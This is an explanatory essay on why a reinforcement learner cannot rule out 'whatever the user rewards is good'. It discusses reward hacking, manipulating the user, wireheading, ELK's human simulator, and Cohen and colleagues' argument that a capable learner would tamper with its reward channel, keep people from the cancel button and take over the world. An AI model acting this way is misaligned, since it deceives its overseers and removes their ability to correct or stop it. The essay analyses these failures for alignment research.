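# Reward and observation as partial feedback: why a reinforcement learner can suppose that whatever the user rewards is good

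## What does a reinforcement learner observe, and what must it infer?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the system receives as it acts. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, with rewards based on human ratings, to shape the behaviour of language models. When the reward expresses a user's approval, the learner observes only the number and whatever its sensors record, and it must infer what the user had in mind. It could conclude that whatever the user rewards is good. This is usually close to what the user meant, but a learner that acts on it can get approval by misleading the user just as well as by doing the work. The trainer, who gives the learner its feedback and is often also the user, would therefore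 like to be able to correct it.

### The reinforcement learning loop

In the formal version by Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The agent sends actions. The environment sends perceptions, and every perception has two parts: a reward, which in their version is a number between 0 and 1, and an observation, which is everything else the agent perceives. Another name for that remainder is sense-data. After a few turns the record looks like this:

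o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ …

where o stands for an observation, r for a reward and a for an action. The agent's policy is a rule that takes the record so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a rule of the same kind, which takes the record so far and gives a probability for each possible next perception.

Suppose a household robot waters plants, using a camera and a probe that measures moisture in the top few centimetres of soil. During the day it waters some of the pots. In the evening its user comes home, looks at the plants and presses one of two buttons on her phone, which sends the robot a reward of 1 or 0. One day the robot might record that the fern was dry and the cactus moist, that it watered the fern, and that it received a reward of 1. The process that led from the fern to that 1 involved the light in the room, the user's eyes, judgement and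 thumb, her phone, and a memory cell inside the robot. This whole process is the reward channel.

Training pushes the policy towards a high total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the robot maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes seven steps later counts for a little under half as much. Legg and Hutter remove γ by allowing only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, which builds the preference about timing into the rewards themselves.

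Legg and Hutter considered two alternatives to a numerical reward. A designer could build the goal into the agent, but that would fix the agent's goal permanently. The user could explain the goal in language, but only to an agent that understands language, which they thought too strong an assumption to make in general (it already fails for dogs and cats). So they added a channel "with the simplest possible semantics", a signal of how good the agent's present situation is. People train animals in much the same way, by rewarding the trick they want.

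### What the learner never receives

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the learner receives the state of the world. In a Markov decision process, the field's most common model of an environment, the learner sees the state at every step, which is enough information to predict the next reward and the next state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that a partially observable Markov decision process relaxes this assumption and gives the learner an observation in place of the state. The watering robot also receives only observations. Its probe reads the top of the soil, but the roots may be standing in water further down. The robot can estimate how wet the soil is below from past readings and from how the plant looks. The estimate may be good, but no reading confirms it directly.

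The learner doesn't receive the user's reasons either. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that most real tasks come with no score, and that the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions, which the user may understand only implicitly. The woman with the fern may want healthy plants, or a room that looks nice to guests, or to keep a promise to the aunt who gave her the fern, and she may never have asked herself which. If she tells the robot "I care about the plants", the microphone records the sentence and it becomes part of the sense-data. The robot has then observed that she said it, but must still infer whether she does care, from the sentence together with everything else.

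Nothing in the record shows whether a reward was deserved. Suppose the robot mists the leaves and leaves the roots dry. The fern looks fresh from the doorway, so the user sends a 1, just as she would for a properly watered plant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of error in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Earlier analyses had assumed that human evaluators observe everything that happens. Lang and colleagues let them see only part of it, and modelled an evaluator who favours, with some noise, whatever course of events she believes to be better. They proved that under certain conditions training must produce policies that make their performance look better than it was ("deceptive inflation"), go to excessive lengths to look good ("overjustification"),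 or both. In their setting it is the human who lacks observations, and the learner may well know more about the fern than its evaluator does, but it still has no signal that separates an earned reward from a mistaken one.

The reward itself, by contrast, is something the agent perceives on every round in classical reinforcement learning, as *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes it. The agent either receives the reward as a separate input or computes it from the record in a given way. Kosoy also studies a variant in which the agent cannot perceive the reward and has to estimate it by some experiment, possibly a costly one. A robot in that variant might have to dig up the fern and look at the roots to learn how well it had done. The standard robot receives its score through the phone signal, whatever the roots look like.

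### Hypotheses, latent propositions and Bayes' rule

Simple reinforcement learners only estimate how much reward each action brings in each situation, and adjust these estimates as rewards come in. The difficulty arises for learners that also build a model of the world in order to plan. Such a learner needs hypotheses. A hypothesis here is an account of how the data arise that gives a probability to each possible record.

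*(Correction: the last sentence above should read "Such a learner needs hypotheses, that is, accounts of how the data arise, each of which gives a probability to every possible record.")*

Most hypotheses include latent propositions, which the learner never observes directly. For example, a robot might explain what it sees by supposing that the fern's roots are dry, that the user cares about the plants, or that Monday's reward was deserved. These propositions gain or lose probability only through what they imply about rewards and sense-data.

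Bayes' rule fixes how much they gain or lose. For two hypotheses it takes its simplest form in odds:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Let A be the hypothesis that the user rewards days on which the robot waters the dry pots and no others, and B the hypothesis that she rewards days on which it waters every pot. The robot starts with even odds, 1:1. On Monday the fern is dry and the cactus is moist. The robot waters only the fern and receives a reward of 1. Suppose this reward has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, where it could only come from a slip of the thumb or a good mood. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds move to 3:1 and the probability of A rises to 75%. If the same thing happens on Tuesday, and slips on different days are independent,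 the odds reach 9:1 and the probability of A rises to 90%.

On Wednesday both pots are dry. The robot waters both and receives a 1, which had a probability of 0.9 under both A and B. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 9:1, and more days like this would not change them. The trainer can easily get evidence that separates A from B by waiting for a day when one pot is moist. But if two hypotheses assigned the same probability to every possible record, the odds between them would always be those set by the learner's starting assumptions.

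### Reward as definition and reward as evidence

A and B are hypotheses about what the user rewards. What is good is a separate question, and researchers have taken two views of how reward bears on it.

In the standard textbook account, reward defines the goal, and events are good for the agent when they bring high reward. The designer must arrange the rewards so that an agent that maximises them also does what the designer wants. Legg and Hutter take this view when they write that the environment implicitly defines the goal, since it determines when rewards arrive. This formalism has no way to represent whether a reward was deserved, so a reward of 1 sent by mistake counts as much as any other reward of 1.

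They also saw a problem with this account. They wrote that a universe has no built-in rewards for particular agents; reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, and something has to do the interpreting. If the agent fully controlled that interpretation, a perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward all the time. They concluded that it would be most accurate to add a third component alongside the agent and the environment, a goal system, which reads the environment's state and sets the agent's reward. For their purposes, they treated the goal system as part of the environment. In the watering example, the goal system is the user with her phone, so treating it as part of the environment makes her one of the things the robot's actions can affect.

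In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton put the textbook view in a strong form, the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2023) set out to specify exactly what goals must be like for this to hold. According to Abel and colleagues' account of the result, if "goals and purposes" means a preference ordering over outcomes, then a suitable reward function exists if and only if the ordering satisfies five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for representing preferences by expected utility, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over time. One of the four, completeness, requires a verdict on every pair of outcomes, so a user who cannot say how a thriving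 fern compares with a dry parquet floor has a goal that no such reward function captures.

Sutton's hypothesis is independent of the user-reward hypothesis, though the two are easy to confuse. Sutton's is a theoretical claim that for every goal, some reward function expresses it. A learner might form the user-reward hypothesis about one particular person, supposing that whatever she actually rewards is good. Even if a perfect reward function for healthy plants exists, the user in the doorway still sends a reward of 1 for misted leaves.

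On the other view, reward is evidence about a separate goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a reward function is only an observation about what its designer wants. The designer chose rewards that lead to the right behaviour in certain training situations, so an agent that meets a new kind of terrain should interpret the reward function with those situations in mind. The paper's method infers the true objective from the designed reward and the training environment, and plans cautiously where that objective remains uncertain. Its evidence is a whole reward function written in advance, whereas the watering robot gets one button press at a time, but in both cases the reward is evidence about what the person wants.

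Leike and colleagues define an agent that has actions, observations and a policy, but no reward function. The agent also interacts with a user in some way, which they leave unspecified. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which the user communicates through a reward. The agent succeeds if it behaves as the user intends, so, they note, the environment alone does not determine success. For Legg and Hutter, by contrast, a full description of the environment determines what the agent should do.

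For a learner built on the textbook view, "good" has no meaning beyond reward, so the user-reward hypothesis is hardly a hypothesis. On the evidential view, the user-reward hypothesis can be false. The competing intended hypothesis is that the good thing is whatever the user was trying to reward, such as a healthy fern. A trainer may reasonably hope to teach the learner which of the two to believe.

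### Partial and complete feedback

What the trainer can teach depends on which propositions she can give feedback on. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, introduced the terms "partial feedback" and "complete feedback" in 2024. Feedback is partial if it covers only some of the propositions that the learner uses. The rest stay latent, as parts of the hypotheses that predict the observable ones. Reinforcement learning is his main example, because only rewards and sense-data come in from outside. Feedback is complete if the trainer can give it on any proposition the learner uses, including its hypotheses about what is good, even if she doesn't comment on everything. (Demski's model is a market of betting programs into which the trainer may insert any program.) With complete feedback, the owner of the fern could mark "whatever I reward is good" as false, and her mark would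 count against that proposition directly. With partial feedback, telling the robot the same thing would only add a sentence to its sense-data. Demski holds that partial feedback always leaves some undesirable hypotheses that the trainer cannot rule out, and he presents complete feedback as necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

Machine learning researchers also use "partial" in another sense, for feedback that shows the learner only the reward of the action it took. This is the case in a bandit problem, where the learner repeatedly chooses among several actions. A robot that waters in the morning, for example, doesn't find out what reward the user would have sent if it had watered at night. With full information, by contrast, the learner sees the reward that every action would have received. A learner with partial feedback can make up for what it doesn't see by exploring. If it tries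 each action often enough under steady conditions, the average reward it observes for each comes close to the true value.

Exploration does nothing to close the gap that Demski describes. Suppose that each evening the user sent the robot a table showing which button she would have pressed for every action it could have taken that day. The robot would then have full feedback in the bandit sense, but it would still observe only rewards, and the table would still list misting the leaves with a reward of 1.

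Rewards can exclude many hypotheses about what is good. A robot that starts with the hypothesis that a soaked cactus is good, and expects a reward of 1 for it, will drop the hypothesis after a run of zeros, by the same arithmetic that favoured A over B. The trainer needs to know which hypotheses rewards and sense-data alone can exclude, and whether the user-reward hypothesis is one of them.

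## Why can no record of rewards rule out "whatever the user rewards is good"?

A run of zeros ruled out the soaked-cactus hypothesis because that hypothesis predicted the wrong rewards. The user-reward hypothesis can't be ruled out this way, because it uses whatever predictions the learner already makes about rewards and adds a claim about what is good, which rewards can't test.

### Predictions and valuations

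A hypothesis that a learner can plan with has two parts. The model, M, gives a probability to every possible record of rewards and sense-data, given the learner's actions. The valuation, G, ranks possible outcomes, including those the learner cannot observe. For the household robot, "the user sends a 1 when the leaves look fresh" belongs to M, and "a fern with wet roots is better than a fern with dry roots" belongs to G.

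M already contains everything the hypothesis implies about the data, so adding G makes no difference to their probability:

P(data | M, G) = P(data | M)

Two hypotheses can pair the same M with different valuations, G₁ and G₂. Their likelihood ratio is P(data | M) ÷ P(data | M), which is 1 for every possible record, so no record can change the odds between them.

The user's values affect which button she presses, and M takes account of this. "The user wants her plants to be healthy" is a claim about a person. It helps to predict what she buys, says and presses, and evidence can make the robot nearly certain of it. G contains the further claim that the robot should count healthy plants, or something else, as good. The robot can know what the user wants without counting it as good, just as a salesman can know exactly what his customer wants and still care only about the sale.

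People do learn from praise and blame what others want of them, and a robot could do the same if it assumed some link between reward and goodness. It might assume, for example, that the user rewards good outcomes and only good outcomes at least 95% of the time. It would build this assumption into its prior, the probabilities it starts with, by giving a low probability to any pair of M and G in which the user often rewards outcomes that are bad according to G. Data that make one model of the user more probable would then also make the valuations that fit that model more probable.

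The user-reward hypothesis meets every assumption of this kind. If whatever the user rewards is good, then by definition she rewards the right outcomes 100% of the time, under every M. The intended hypothesis meets the assumption only if she makes few mistakes. Raising the required accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore makes the assumption harder for the intended hypothesis to meet, while the user-reward hypothesis still meets it.

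### Twenty days with the fern

Let the letters A, B and C now stand for three new hypotheses:

- A: watered plants are good, and the user rewards watering.
- B: whatever the user rewards is good, and she rewards plants that look watered.
- C: watered plants are good, but the user rewards plants that look watered.

B and C have the same model of the user and differ only in their valuation. The robot starts out trusting its user, with priors of 0.90 for A and 0.05 each for B and C.

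It works for twenty days and receives one reward each evening. On seventeen of them, looks and fact agree. Either the robot waters the fern and it looks fresh, or it doesn't and the fern droops. All three hypotheses give the same probability to the rewards on those days, so the probabilities stay where they were. On the other three days the robot mists the leaves, its probe reads dry soil, the fern looks fresh from the doorway and the user sends a 1. Under A, where this takes a slip of the thumb, each such reward has a probability of 0.05. Under B and C it has a probability of 0.95. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the three rewards gives

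A: 0.90 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.00011
B: 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.04287
C: 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.04287

and dividing by their sum gives the last row of the table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After the 17 days of agreement | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After one misleading day | 32.1% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| After two | 2.4% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| After three | 0.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

The user's mistakes have ruled out A, which was right about what is good and wrong only about what she rewards. They have not changed how likely B is relative to C, and more days of the same sort will not change it either. If she buys a moisture meter and begins to reward only wet soil, the robot will need a new model of her, but it can combine that model with either valuation.

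B rose from 5% to almost 50% because the data shifted probability from one model of the user to another, and the prior had divided the second model evenly between B and C. With priors of 0.001 for B and 0.099 for C, the same twenty days would have left B at 1% and C at about 99%, because the data cannot favour one valuation over another.

A more careful user would not have ruled out A, but she would not have ruled out the user-reward hypothesis either. That hypothesis can also be combined with A's model, so that whatever she rewards is good and she rewards watering. The combined version predicts the same rewards as A on every day, so twenty days without a mistake would not have changed the odds between them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reached a closely related conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, that an idealised agent may decide we were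 satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

### Telling the learner in words

Telling the robot what is good doesn't help it decide between B and C. Suppose the user says to it, "What's good is a healthy fern, even when I press the wrong button." Her sentence contradicts B, but the robot receives it as sense-data, so it can shift the odds only if B and C gave it different probabilities. B and C share a model of the user as someone who likes healthy plants, judges them from the doorway and talks about them as plant owners do. If that model gives the sentence a probability of 0.2, both B and C give it 0.2, and the odds stay at 1:1.

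The robot can still learn from what she says. If she adds that she will push a finger into the soil from now on, the robot will expect rewards to follow wet soil. Even a robot guided by B will then start to water the roots, because its forecast of the rewards has changed. If she stopped checking, it would go back to misting the leaves.

If the robot can talk, she might also send a 0 whenever it claims that whatever she rewards is good and a 1 whenever it denies this. B predicts these rewards just as well as C does. The robot learns that denying the hypothesis brings a reward, so a robot that believes B has a good reason to deny it.

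A designer could instead build in the assumption that the user's statements about what is good are usually true. The user's sentence would then favour C. But this assumption links speech to goodness just as the earlier one linked reward to goodness, and a new hypothesis, "whatever the user says is good is good", fits it perfectly. To treat the user's sentence as a direct judgment against B, the robot would need complete feedback, as in Demski's market.

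### Wireheading and human manipulation

Demski names two kinds of undesired hypothesis that reinforcement learning cannot rule out. A wireheading hypothesis predicts high reward if the learner takes control of the reward channel. For example, the robot might write a 1 into its own memory cell or use the user's phone to send the signal. A human-manipulation hypothesis predicts high reward if the learner influences the person who gives the reward. The robot might mist the leaves, tell the user that the fern is thriving, or ask for its reward when she has had a glass of wine. On days when the robot does neither kind of thing, both hypotheses can predict exactly the same rewards as the intended one, so a record of those days supports all three equally.

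Punishment doesn't remove these hypotheses. If the trainer catches the robot reaching for her phone and sends a 0, the robot has evidence that an attempt she catches in time brings a 0. It has no evidence about an attempt that succeeds, because her 0 no longer arrives after a successful attempt. Similarly, a 0 for a lie she sees through is evidence only about lies she sees through.

Both hypotheses may well predict rewards correctly. A robot that controls its memory cell will receive a 1, and a user who believes that the fern is thriving will send a 1. The trainer therefore has no false belief about rewards to correct. She wants the robot to regard such rewards as worthless, but that is a value judgment, and she can send the robot only data.

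Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates this ambiguity with a learner being trained to recognise strawberries. One person puts a strawberry from a farm on a pedestal, and a second person sees it, classifies it and presses a button that marks it as a positive example. The trainers mean the label to refer to the strawberry, but the learner gets the label from the button press at the end of this causal chain. As long as nothing interferes with the chain, "there is a strawberry on the pedestal", "the second person thinks there is a strawberry" and "someone has pressed the button" all fit the labels.

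The fern's reward channel has the same structure. What the robot values could be the wet roots, the fresh leaves, the user's judgement, the press of her thumb or the 1 in the memory cell. If it is her judgement, manipulating her is one way for the robot to get what it values. If it is the 1 in the memory cell, wireheading is the most direct way.

### The same pattern without reward

The ambiguity also arises when a system learns to answer questions and isn't rewarded for acting in the world. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery by searching through plans, many of them too complicated for people to follow. A component called the predictor works out what the camera would show after each plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video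 looks good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, could still produce a perfect video.

In such a case the predictor forecast the video correctly by predicting the tampering, so its computation must contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer. They might use cases in which a weak AI runs the vault and every attempt at tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter still answers truthfully in cases that nobody can judge.

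Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's state into human terms and reports the result. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in the room, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer. People believe the truth in all the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and receive the same score. But after a theft that no human could detect from the video, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

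A single reliable label on an undetectable theft would expose the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues look for ways to produce such a label. In one approach, a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the case herself. In their example, the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer happens to check numbers 12, 90 and 17 and sees nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct, and a reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong.

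But the label does not rule out a simulator that imitates a better-informed observer, one who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. This reporter matches the operator's labels and fails only later, when the AI tampers with the camera using physics that no human knows. If AI assistants teach the human labellers more physics, the labellers can catch more of this tampering, but Christiano and colleagues argue that in the worst case the predictor still has information that the labellers lack. The moisture meter had the same limitation in the fern example, because it changed what the user would reward, and a robot that values her rewards could adjust to that change.

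### Mistaken and perfect feedback

Human mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because the simulator copies the mistakes and so matches the labels. To limit this effect, Christiano and colleagues suggest that trainers could penalise only answers that a person confidently judges to be worse than some alternative, and could train an AI critic to point out how that person might be wrong. Trainers could also look for learning methods that need less data. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn the direct translator, they could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. But Christiano and colleagues treat errors as a side issue, because even perfect labels would fit both reporters.

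Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned both observations into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the training environment as a causal diagram that includes the agent's answer, the evaluator's verdict and the score. They call an agent robustly capable if it behaves optimally, as measured by the training score, across a range of circumstances, and honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable. Their "evaluation simulator" is the human simulator with any evaluation process in place of the human.

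Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator in almost all settings where the agent makes a single decision and its answer affects only its score. Mistakes are learnable if, in some training circumstances, the best guess about what the evaluator will think differs from the best guess about what is true. A habit of judging ferns by their leaves counts, but random slips do not. Because the answer can affect only the score, the theorem does not cover a robot that can influence its user.

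This result is harsher than the one for the fern, where the user's mistakes did not rule out C. A Bayesian learner can predict a mistaken reward and still regard it as mistaken, so the mistake doesn't count against C. But Friedl and colleagues' agent can only give an answer, and it loses points if it answers truthfully where the evaluator is wrong.

The other theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, a system trained on them may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem assumes that the training procedure is indifferent between agents that are equally capable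 in training, and shows that such a procedure may produce the evaluation simulator in this case. It does not show that the procedure will do so, and it does not cover procedures with a built-in preference for honest agents.

### How much depends on the prior

The argument about rewards also applies only if the learner can represent the user-reward hypothesis. If a designer limited the robot to ten valuations, all about soil moisture and leaf colour, no amount of evidence would lead it to value the user's button presses. Such a list is feasible for a watering robot but much harder to draw up for a general-purpose learner, which has to be able to form valuations that its designer never thought of. A general-purpose learner already represents rewards in order to predict them, and needs only one more step to count them as good. If the designer excluded that one hypothesis, similar ones would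 remain, such as "whatever makes the user reach for her phone with a smile is good".

Science can cope with rival theories that fit the same data because most of them differ in some prediction. For example, the hypothesis that the user will start to reward dry ferns next June fits every record so far, but the robot can test it then. B and C, however, give the same probability to every record that the robot could ever receive, so waiting does not help. What the robot should do still depends on which is true. Under B, it has no reason to water the roots if misting the leaves is easier and earns the same reward.

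None of this makes B likely. If a learner starts with odds of a million to one in favour of C over B, the data cannot change those odds, and for practical purposes the problem is solved. But B gains on A whenever the user makes a mistake. Each misleading reward in the fern example multiplies the odds in B's favour by 19. If A starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 over B, it is still favoured by about 2.8 to 1 after two such rewards, but after three, B is favoured by about 7 to 1. A prior that favours the intended hypothesis therefore offers lasting protection only if it also favours the version in which the user is fallible.

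So the designer needs a reason for the learner to start with the right odds. Simplicity is the usual candidate, since learners commonly give simpler hypotheses a higher prior, but it could favour either side here. B's valuation refers to the reward, which the robot already represents. C's valuation requires the robot to represent wet roots, which a model that predicts rewards from the look of the leaves may not need.

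Christiano and colleagues examined this kind of remedy for the two reporters: a penalty added to the training score that would favour the direct translator even when both gave identical answers. A penalty on complexity would do this only while the translation is simpler than the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people think. That model has a fixed size, but the translation becomes more complicated as the predictor's picture of the world moves away from the human one. If the predictor reasons in terms of fields and atoms, a rule for finding diamonds in its state could be longer than a model of a person.

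A penalty on computing time has a similar problem. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the human simulator must work out what a person would believe for every question. But if the training questions are easy enough for a person, this takes little computation, and searching through an enormous predictor could take more. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this approach than about a penalty on complexity, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might give the translator a lasting advantage in speed. Later, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discussed proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state. A human simulator can also earn this reward, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that fit the video.

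Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however rare, so a penalty that fails their test might still work on most real networks. Whether it does depends on how particular systems learn. A trainer who suspects her robot started with the wrong odds between B and C cannot correct them by sending more rewards.

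## What would a capable learner do about the ambiguity?

Rewards can't help a learner choose between two valuations that come with the same predictions. But some accounts of where reward comes from make different predictions, at least about situations that haven't come up yet, and a capable learner could deliberately create such a situation. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2022 that an advanced learner would do this, and that the result would lead it to take over the reward channel. Michael Cohen, the first author, explained the reasoning in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

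### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box has a screen that always correctly shows how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be, with a number between 0 and 1. Someone who wants an AI to improve the world points a camera at the screen, runs the image through a program that recognises digits, and sends the result to the AI as its reward. Nobody can give the AI a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

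The fern's owner sometimes rewarded the wrong thing. Cohen chose the box example to set that problem aside, because the box never makes that mistake. He dislikes the term "specification gaming", a common name for an AI exploiting a badly chosen objective, because it suggests that a better objective would have prevented the trouble. In the box example the objective is right, but the number still has to reach the learner through some physical process.

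As long as nothing odd happens to that process, at least two models explain every reward so far. In the distal model (far from the learner's own computation), the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model (close to that computation), it equals the number in the camera's view. Other models are even more proximal, such as one in which the reward equals the number sent down the wire from the digit-reading program. Cohen and colleagues describe this as the difference between a message and its referent. The reward is a message about the state of the world, and a learner that has only seen the two agree cannot tell which one it should pursue.

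Now suppose the box shows 0.4 and the learner puts a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 1. The camera reads the paper, and the reward is 1.

Even a learner that began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the distal model would favour the proximal model after two tests. If, allowing for occasional glitches, a reward of 1 has a probability of 0.99 under the proximal model and 0.01 under the distal model, each test that yields this reward multiplies the odds by 99 in favour of the proximal model. The first sheet of paper would reduce the distal model's lead to about 10 to 1, and a second, independent test would put the proximal model ahead by about 10 to 1.

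The distal and proximal models differ on what causes the reward, so an experiment can distinguish them, unlike hypotheses B and C in the fern example, which shared a model of the user. The result can only favor the proximal model, because the camera sits between the box and the learner, so the reward will never follow the box when the camera records something else.

However, the test only settles what produces the rewards, not whether those rewards are worth pursuing. A learner that valued a good world for its own sake could conclude that paper produces rewards and that rewards produced by paper are worthless, which was hypothesis C. The learner in Cohen's argument can't reach that conclusion, because rewards are its information about what to pursue, and it pursues whatever they turn out to track. It can move from A to B, but C isn't among its hypotheses. Much of the dispute about the argument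 is over whether capable learners have to work this way.

### Six assumptions

The argument needs more than the bare possibility of a test. Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions, which in simplified form are:

1. A sufficiently advanced learner forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs the cost of a test against the value of the answer.
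3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. If it has a rich enough range of actions, it can probably gain lasting control of the reward channel, unless some theoretical argument rules this out.
6. It can probably beat a weaker opponent in a game, if winning is possible.

Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of a learner that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points, test its guesses, and spend the remaining plays using what it found. The assumption fails for tasks so narrow that a policy fixed in advance can do them without reasoning about reward.

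It also fails for a learner that settles on one idea too soon. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end as before. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Cohen considers it a failure of open-mindedness that limits how capable such an agent can be, since an agent that still received rewards ought to try one of the two ideas, that the coin is rewarded or that reaching the end is, and correct itself at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering can itself count as goal misgeneralisation. That seems fair from the designer's side, because the learned goal matched the intended one during training and departs from it later. But the learner with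 the sheet of paper has made no mistake about where its rewards come from, so better reasoning about rewards would not stop it from tampering.

Whether a test is worth its cost depends on how long the learner expects to go on acting. Cohen's example of a pointless test is one between two hypotheses when the first is a billion times more likely than the second and only five rewards remain. A rough calculation shows how the quantities trade off. Suppose the learner expects 0.6 per step from improving the world, and 1 per step from controlling the camera if the proximal model is true. Suppose also that the test costs it one step's reward, and ignore the cost of gaining control afterwards. If p is the probability it gives to the proximal model and N is the number of steps ahead, the test pays when

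p × 0.4 × N > 0.6, or N > 1.5 ÷ p

If p is 1%, 150 steps are enough, but if p is one in a billion, the learner would need 1.5 billion. The calculation doesn't apply to a learner that doesn't average over its hypotheses in this way, and Cohen has designed such a learner. He put rational planning on the list for that reason, although he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such a learner by accident.

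### Chess

The size of p depends on the learner's prior, and Cohen gives a clear case in which his own argument fails. Take a learner that has only played chess and observed chessboards. Its distal model, that reward comes from winning, is short. Its proximal model has to include a planet, a computer on that planet that simulates a chess game, and a process in the computer that registers a win. If the learner favours simple hypotheses, it gives the proximal model so much less prior probability than the distal one that a test would be a waste of time.

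The chess player would also struggle to run a test. It would have to find pawn moves that got it rewarded for a game it hadn't won, perhaps by sending a signal to the people watching. A learner that acts in the wider world has far more options, and Cohen expects a brilliant one to find an experiment it would lose little by running.

A bias towards simple models also gives such a learner less protection. If its job already requires it to understand computers, cameras and the people who run them, it has most of the parts of the proximal model, and adding that its reward is what a particular camera sees makes the model only slightly more complex. So the bias towards the distal model is likely to be weak in the tasks for which people would most like a general-purpose learner. Cohen and colleagues' argument requires only that the proximal model be plausible enough to be worth testing, even if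 the distal model is simpler.

### A button for rewards that don't count

One of Cohen's interviewers suggested putting the sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the learner that those rewards don't count. Cohen asked how the trainer would tell it. The trainer might hold up the paper so that the camera reads a 1, then press a button that sends "this reward does not count" to the learner's computer.

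The distal model doesn't change, but the proximal model now needs an extra clause: the reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button. The learner receives no valid reward on the cancelled occasions, so the proximal model can assign them any number without conflicting with the data. With this clause, the proximal model again fits the whole record, including every demonstration with the paper.

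The button has some effect, because it makes the proximal model a little longer without lengthening the distal model. Cohen thought moves like this might make the proximal model so complicated, compared with the distal model, that the learner never considers it. He said he would be interested in people working out whether that is reasonable.

The formula above gives some idea of how much complexity this would take. Suppose the prior probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit of description. At 20 extra bits, p is about one in a million, and a test is worthwhile for any learner with at least about 1.6 million steps left. At ten steps a second, that is less than two days. At 40 extra bits, the same calculation gives more than 5,000 years. A few dozen extra bits could therefore be enough to keep a learner from ever testing its reward channel.

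A button for cancelling rewards probably can't make proximal models, which equate reward with the number the learner receives, complex enough for the learner to reject them. Such a model only has to add a clause about the button, and the clause is the same length whether the trainer cancels three rewards or three thousand. If she adds a lever and a spoken password, a slightly more proximal model covers all three: the reward is whatever number arrives and nobody cancels. A learner that predicts what its trainers do must already represent the button, so part of the clause adds no complexity. The designer could instead lower the prior of proximal models by hand, but she would first need a way to recognise them all. A learner that has accepted the amended model also has a new reason to keep people away from the button.

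### From a sheet of paper to lasting control

A sheet of paper in front of the camera brings high rewards only until someone takes it away. The owner would notice, and would probably switch the learner off. When an interviewer asked why the learner wouldn't change a line of its own code, Cohen answered that setting the memory cell to its maximum is a poor plan if people can reset it the next day. For a learner that cares about reward over a long future, good plans are ones that people cannot reverse, and Cohen concludes that the best of them would be to take over the world and direct all available resources to protecting the camera.

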